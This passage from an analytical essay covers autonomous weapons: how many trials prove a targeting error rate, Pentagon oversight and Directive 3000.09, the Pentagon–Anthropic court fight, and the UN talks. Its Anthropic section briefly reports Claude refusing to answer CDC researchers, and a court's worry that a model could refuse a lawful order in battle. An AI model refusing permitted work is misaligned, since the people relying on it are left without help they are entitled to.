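States could reduce some of these differences by measuring how well soldiers identify targets, as psychologists have begun to do with pictures of aircraft, and by recording failures. A draft defence bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026 would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

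Publication is more difficult. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that the Pentagon's operational test office took its annual reports off the public internet, including those that had been public for years. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. Critics suspect that the Pentagon wants less scrutiny, and the law requires the office to publish the reports online. Still, the official's worry has no real equivalent for cars, since other road users don't look for a robotaxi's faults in order to attack it. Inspectors with security clearance could review the weapons data without publishing it, but outside researchers could not repeat their analysis as they can with Waymo's.

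Better data can't fix the lack of consent. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis either, but California could ban Waymo from its freeways after a few incidents in which nobody got hurt. People in a village in the path of an autonomous weapon have no regulator to complain to. That is a reason to require more proof for a weapon than for a car, though testing is still useful.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

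The formula used to calculate how many miles would support a claim about deaths also works for separate trials. If a weapon encounters n civilian objects in tests and attacks none of them, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a wrongful attack is below about 3/n per encounter. To conclude that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials with no wrongful attacks, or about 4,700 with one.

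An army could easily do this without firing the weapon. Testers can mount its sensors on an aircraft, fly past buses and lorries, and record which ones the software would have attacked.

In the earlier hypothetical search for missile launchers, even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 left a 10% chance of attacking at least one of 100 civilian trucks. Cutting that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 trials without an error. The law of war doesn't specify an acceptable rate, so somebody has to choose one before testing can show whether a weapon is acceptable.

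The conclusion also holds only if the encounters in the tests are a fair sample of those the weapon will have in use. Three thousand passes over the same 30 trucks at one desert range are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000.

Even a varied set of trials may not represent conditions in a new theatre of war. Suppose the weapon never errs on the kinds of vehicle used in its tests, but one civilian vehicle in ten in the new country is a local model that it mistakes for a launcher 5% of the time. Its overall error rate there is 0.5%, five times the limit the testers thought they had established. Waymo can test its cars in a new city for months with a person at the wheel before it removes the driver, but an army usually can't test a weapon in the country where it is about to fight.

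An adapting enemy causes a deeper problem because he, rather than chance, decides what the weapon encounters. If he starts disguising his launchers as grain lorries, the weapon will at first miss them. The commander may then widen the target profile to include grain lorries, and the weapon will start destroying real ones. Tests of the old profile don't show how the weapon will perform with the new one. An enemy who finds a rare arrangement of heat and metal that makes the weapon attack a bus can also reproduce it whenever he wants to cause an outrage. A fault that would occur once in 5,000 random encounters has a better than even chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials, but it may become more common once an enemy starts looking for it.

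Testers can respond by hiring people to play the enemy. The Senate committee's draft moves in this direction, since it would require proof that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Such exercises find weaknesses that random trials miss, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how the testers' ingenuity compares with the enemy's.

### Missiles, ships and radars

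Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody has to certify a weapon against every kind of target, because some targets are easy to define and hard to confuse with anything civilian. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves at close to the speed of sound, which no airliner does. An enemy can send a decoy that behaves like a missile, but a gun that fires at it wastes ammunition and kills nobody. To make a real missile look more like an airliner, the enemy has to fly it higher or slower, which also makes it easier to see and hit.

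Navies could collect a lot of evidence about such weapons without a war. A ship's air-defence software can run for months without being able to fire, while the crew records every civilian aircraft it would have engaged. A ship that encounters 50 civilian aircraft a day would reach 3,000 in two months, although repeated flights on the same route provide less evidence than varied ones. The navy would still have to launch practice missiles to learn how often the software misses a real one.

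Warships and military radars are also good candidates. Software can recognize a warship by its size and distinctive shape, and a radar by the frequency and rhythm of its pulses. But even when the software identifies the target correctly, an attack could harm civilians, because the warship may be moored beside a ferry or the radar may be on a hospital roof. Testing the software can't show who will be nearby, so the commander still needs to limit where the weapon operates.

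Even a narrow class of targets requires care. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a friendly Tornado that matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Thousands of successful trials with working transponders would not have revealed the fault. Finding it required testing a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

So the reply succeeds for a limited group of weapons, roughly those whose targets the ICRC would still allow. It fails for Arkin's robot at the checkpoint, because whether a driver is a bomber or a frightened father depends on his intentions, and testers can't easily build a representative sample of those. Certification would be hardest where the humanitarian argument is strongest, when soldiers face people at close range and fear affects their judgement.

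### How armed forces test weapons now

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether any new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military lawyers review new weapons under Pentagon policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

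A lawyer reviewing a rifle only has to ask whether it shoots where the soldier aims, because the soldier distinguishes combatants from civilians. When she reviews an autonomous weapon, she also has to examine how it selects targets. She depends on engineers' tests to learn how often the software errs and in what conditions, so her review cannot be more reliable than those tests.

Engineers first test whether a weapon meets its specifications. Operational testing then determines whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. In the United States, an office independent of the armed services oversees this stage. By law it approves the test plans of programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop (in 2020 dollars) or $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). Those thresholds suit fighter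 jets and missile shields, but a cheap drone with new targeting software could fall below both.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but that the number of programmes the office oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Some programmes had finished testing or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. The office had also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, and its staff reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Those gaps matter for autonomous weapons because jamming is one of the main reasons for buying them. The GAO did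 not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

Hegseth has defended faster procurement by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because soldiers without a working defence against drones die while testing continues. But like the argument for releasing slightly safer cars early, his works only if the new system is an improvement, and it takes testing to find that out.

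The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the test office's budget by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would require the office to check autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies. Even if Congress passes that requirement, the office would need the money and specialists to meet it.

### Ten military AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, is a rare outside look at how the Pentagon manages AI projects. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets for this approach, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets do not have the force of a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

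Between June and August 2025 the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, each about a single AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, but also surveillance processing and other tools that are not weapons. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these counts.

| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
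| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether such monitoring would happen | 3 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets | 4 |

A good review finds risks, so the six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the worrying ones. The four that had found none may have been safer, at an earlier stage, or less carefully examined. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are a clearer weakness. Waymo discovered its cars' trouble with closed lanes by monitoring them after release. An army that doesn't monitor a weapon in use will be slow to notice that the enemy has changed the conditions under which the weapon passed its tests.

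Ten projects can't represent a department that had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, as the GAO warned. The audit's findings about the central office are firmer because they don't depend on the survey. By February 2026 the office's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems during that period that collaboration could have eased.

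The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Neither recommendation would require a project to measure how often its software misidentifies a target, or how often a soldier would misidentify one.

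## United States military policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, binds the armed forces, unlike the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the White House ordered another revision in June 2026. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had gone to court in a separate dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI.

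### What the directive asks of people

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model.

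The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Such a requirement would rule out every weapon that meets the directive's definition of autonomous, but the directive explains how to get such weapons approved. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023 and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiment, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

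The directive never defines "appropriate", but its other requirements give some idea of what the Pentagon means. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must make clear what the weapon will do by itself and how to switch it off. These requirements allow people to exercise their judgement mostly through limits set in advance.

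A narrow mission, such as ten minutes over empty ground, would probably meet the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement. For an overnight search across a whole district, the policy is unclear, and the officials who review the weapon have to decide. The Pentagon has some reason to keep the term flexible, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human involvement than a weapon that hunts vehicles. But the vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to tell when someone has broken the rule.

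### Which weapons need senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing covers what an enemy might do, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings later change substantially.

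Several kinds of weapon don't need this review. The examples below apply the directive's definitions to typical cases.

| Weapon | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor supervises | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against equipment | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against equipment | No |
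| Device that picks out vehicles and stalls their engines with microwaves | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs senior review because none of the exemptions covers it. The ICRC wants states to prohibit such weapons.

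In "cases of urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The weapon must still be tested, reviewed for legality and designed for human judgement, but under a waiver senior officials don't check whether the developers have met these requirements. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and doesn't require the Pentagon to announce them.

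It is hard to know how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The armed forces may have built nothing that needed the review, or they may have kept the reviews secret.

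### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It required the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

The memorandum gives few details about what the update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, respect for the chain of command, and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes supervising the system rather than approving its actions. It does not repeat or withdraw the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

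No public version of the update seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new directive without publishing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the update tightens or loosens it.

In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that haste could weaken reviews and lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. The adversary would then gain more from the political damage than from the strike itself.

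Other critics of the directive want it to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is now as much a weapon as the drone that delivers the explosive. The 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes a stand-alone decision-support tool such as Maven. A wider definition could draw senior officials' attention to the stage at which the error about the school at Minab entered the target list. Unless it were worded narrowly, it could also swamp them with reviews of ordinary office software.

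### Targeting doctrine for machines that act first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it for an article carried on NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

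When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the statement describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the statement doesn't define "critical operational decisions", so it doesn't commit the Pentagon to having a person approve every strike. Close-in guns on American warships already select missiles and fire at them in automatic mode, so the claim about AI is true only if the Pentagon doesn't count the guns' software as AI.

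The doctrine describes a future in which people would supervise attacks instead of approving them, which Directive 3000.09 already permits. How much this supervision matters depends on how long the supervisor has to stop an attack. The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and raise the pace of operations, so supervisors would have less time than people have now. It also says that automation cannot replace human thinking, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but leaves others to write them.

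### The Senate's draft and nuclear launch

A directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its draft defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says more about what a weapon must provide:

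- Operators can supervise it and can intervene or end its operation.
- A fail-safe lets them take manual control.
- They receive enough data to monitor it.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement and set up the repository for failures and near misses. The record-keeping rule may be the most useful, because without records investigators struggle to establish whether a person or the software chose a target. The supervision rule could be hard to apply to weapons that armies buy to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, since nobody can supervise a drone that is out of contact. The committee nevertheless told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

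The draft contains one outright ban, which would stop the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The case for it holds even if machines are no worse than people at most decisions, because a single mistake could kill millions, nobody can recall a missile after launch, and testers have no sample of real nuclear crises to estimate an error rate from. A president's delay may also allow time to discover a false alarm.

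The ban would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. The person making the final decision would also depend on warning systems. If AI wrongly identified an incoming attack, a president with a few minutes to respond might have no better way to check the warning than the reviewers had to check the database entry for Minab. A rule on nuclear launch therefore also needs to require independent sources of warning, so that one software error can't produce all the evidence of an attack.

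These rules remained proposals. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, mostly requires the Pentagon to consider similar issues when it updates the directive. The Arms Control Association thought it was uncertain whether Congress would adopt the Senate rules, and no final act containing them seems to have appeared by early December.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by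 7 January.

Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, although the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under the November memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The command has less to do with autonomy, as Directive 3000.09 defines it, than its name suggests. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that people steer. It would not change the rules on human judgement, but it could give the officials who apply those rules many more weapons to review and press them to decide quickly.

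The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing, so an organisation whose job is to field weapons quickly would also help decide whether they are ready. The draft would also give the Pentagon's independent test office the job of verifying that autonomous weapons work. A final law would need to specify whose judgment prevails if the command and the office disagree.

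### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

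In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's main reason for refusing autonomous warfare was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for a job in which mistakes could be so grave. He said the company set the limits because it knew how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. His objection to surveillance was that AI allows monitoring on a scale that existing law did not foresee. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better test results might not have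 fully resolved the disagreement.

Many military uses fell outside Anthropic's refusal, including Claude's role in the targeting software for the strikes on Iran. Anthropic was therefore objecting to autonomous weapons and not to decision support.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. It might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

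At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. He made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and by the autumn it had won one case and lost the other.

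| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
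| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
| Free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |

In March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that returned matters to where they stood before 27 February while the case continued. It left the Pentagon free to take any other lawful action, according to WFMD. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

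In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the government had not given the company a proper chance to respond before acting, and that the designation violated the statute. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Judge Lin considered this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's continued pursuit of a contract with Anthropic. She and both parties agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

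The appeals court considered the narrower question of whether Hegseth had reasonably found a risk under the 2018 law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the majority thought he had. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority reasoned that if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, soldiers could die, whatever its maker intended. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

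The evidence behind that finding is disputable. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also said that the company never objected to particular operations, which conflicts with the majority's account of the second incident. Still, the general worry is reasonable, because companies train models to refuse some requests, and neither they nor the Pentagon can be certain when a model will refuse.

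Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before doing the analysis the law requires (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by early December. Until it does, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts, despite the ruling in California (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

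Neither court decided whether an autonomous weapon may lawfully use a language model to pick targets, or whether Claude could do so reliably. A final ruling against Anthropic would not be evidence that such a weapon is safe. If Anthropic eventually wins, the government will have one fewer way to penalise it, but the Pentagon can still buy another company's model to pick targets.

### Who should set the limits

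The government's case rests on who has the authority to make military decisions. Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement on the August ruling for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said that forces that depend on its product face uncertainty if the company "reserves control over lawful military uses".

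There are good reasons to prevent AI companies from controlling software the military depends on. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know before a battle whether his software will work. The June memorandum made this principle policy. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

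Refusing in advance to sell a product for one purpose is different from switching it off during an operation. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits on Claude's use beforehand, could not enforce them remotely, and repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Its view of Claude's reliability also deserves weight because it knows the model's failures better than most buyers do. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, and the government feared that it would refuse a legitimate order. Either danger is a reason to test the model thoroughly before anyone relies on it in combat.

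OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). Hegseth's January order applies to AI contracts in general, so other laboratories that sign one under it must also accept "any lawful use". How much they give up depends on what else the contract says and what the law forbids. The clause by itself does not rule out autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows those that pass its review.

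If elected authorities rather than vendors should set the limits, those limits have to be clear enough for others to check. The main American rule is a policy that officials can waive without telling the public, its replacement is overdue or unpublished, and the new targeting doctrine is not public either. The government's argument would be more convincing if Congress passed something like the Senate draft. A company asked to accept "any lawful use" would then know which autonomous weapons the law allowed and what records the Pentagon had to keep when it used them.

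## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

American officials can waive or rewrite their own rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty would be harder to change and could bind other countries too. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing one since 2014.

### A forum where one state can block the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add rules on particular weapons through separate protocols. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

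The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, as the Government of the Netherlands noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore apply to the armies most likely to use them, if their governments ratified it. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of those governments could block it.

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016 (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A formal Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, began work in 2017. In 2023 it agreed that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of autonomous weapons' operations (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*). The parties then asked the group to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of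 instrument it would be, such as a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired this work and repeatedly revised a "rolling text" over 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

Most states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and allow others under conditions. They disagree about which weapons to ban. A ban limited to weapons that nobody could use lawfully would change little, because the law of war already forbids their use.

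The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects are unpredictable. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same way. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

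The ICRC's worry about surrender applies even to a gun guarding an empty stretch of border, where a military planner might see little danger to civilians. A soldier who walked towards the gun to give himself up would still trigger it.

The ICRC would confine the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

### From the December draft to the September report

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, the deadline. To meet it, the chair had the delegations "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for letting a session run late, and they finished in the early hours of 5 September.

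The table compares the report with the 18 December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The final column relies on descriptions by the chair and delegations in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a speech-recognition transcript of a meeting held the following week, and on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). These accounts are more reliable on the substance of the changes than on the exact wording.

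| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks | Same basic idea, with more detail on capability and on groups of targets |
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Bans their use | Restrictions remain |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Bans use of the weapon | No clear ban, according to Brazil |
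| Making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Absent |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Apparently "control and human judgment" |
| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements; military objects only | Some measures remain, but the limit to military objects does not |
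| Changes to the weapon | No significant change to its mission parameters without a human; legal review of major modifications | Both absent, according to France |
| Risk reduction | Legal reviews, tests, training and steps against bias | Legal reviews and a range of other measures remain, but not references to design and development |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Absent |
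| Accountability | States and individuals stay responsible; states investigate incidents | Responsibility remains, but France wants more on how to apply it |

The characterisation is probably the group's main achievement, because states had failed for years to agree on what they were talking about. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch explained on the record how he interpreted it. He said the test was what a weapon "is capable of", not what its makers designed it for. A weapon that chooses targets from a general class, such as all tanks, falls within the characterisation. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as one formation that the attackers have picked out. The Pentagon's directive draws much the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

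Austria complained that the group had lost "important paragraphs" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It had named one of the lost paragraphs, the former paragraph 34, which the chair dropped on 3 September. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Austria described the paragraph as covering "manufacturing and other issues", so it was almost certainly the December clause on making and transferring weapons. The loss is significant because this clause would have applied before anyone used the weapon. In den Bosch explained that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

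Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states behind other late changes to the text. These changes removed the references to ethics and to design and development, and narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to the law of war. The chair describes the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader. Both descriptions exclude police use, which was one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting a ban on weapons that target people.

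The late changes also removed four requirements, for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version of the text, but the December draft contains none of these words. It does require people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July draft included all four requirements, so the group added them in 2026 and removed them within months. They were vague without a required failure rate, but they would have given a lawyer something to ask the engineers for.

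The clause on mission parameters may have stayed in the draft until the final evening. That afternoon, Turkey was still explaining its reading of a subparagraph on them. A week later, France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters among the report's omissions. This omission seems more serious than the missing reference to ethics, because a weapon that can widen its own search area can undo a limit its commander set before launch.

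Delegations disagree about whether the report keeps the two tiers. France and Spain said it does, while Cuba regretted their absence. Both views are understandable because the report still separates prohibitions from regulations, but its prohibitions appear to cover only what the law already forbids.

### What states and campaigners want

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants states to decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Under this approach, other states could object that a particular form of control was inadequate only if the attack itself broke the law. Russia also sees no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war.

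The United States also opposed a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March. In September its delegate praised the agreed text and proposed to continue by "elaborating and clarifying how IHL [international humanitarian law] rules apply". The delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Campaigners suspect that such requests are delaying tactics. They may be right, but states still have real questions to settle, such as how large a software update must be before lawyers have to review the weapon again.

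Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not settle what kind of instrument might follow. It reads each "must" as a reminder of duties states already have. It restated its long-held position that the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument.

China and the United Kingdom were less specific. China supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and "a mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage, but did not tell the meeting whether the rules should be binding. The United Kingdom wanted "a way forward that can command broad support". Because the forum works by consensus, this neutral-sounding aim tends to favour the states that want the least.

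Austria argued the opposite. Its delegate said that "humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems" and that another mandate merely to deliberate "will not solve any outstanding issues". The ICRC calls new prohibitions beyond existing law "indispensable". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September text (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

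### What the phrases would commit a state to

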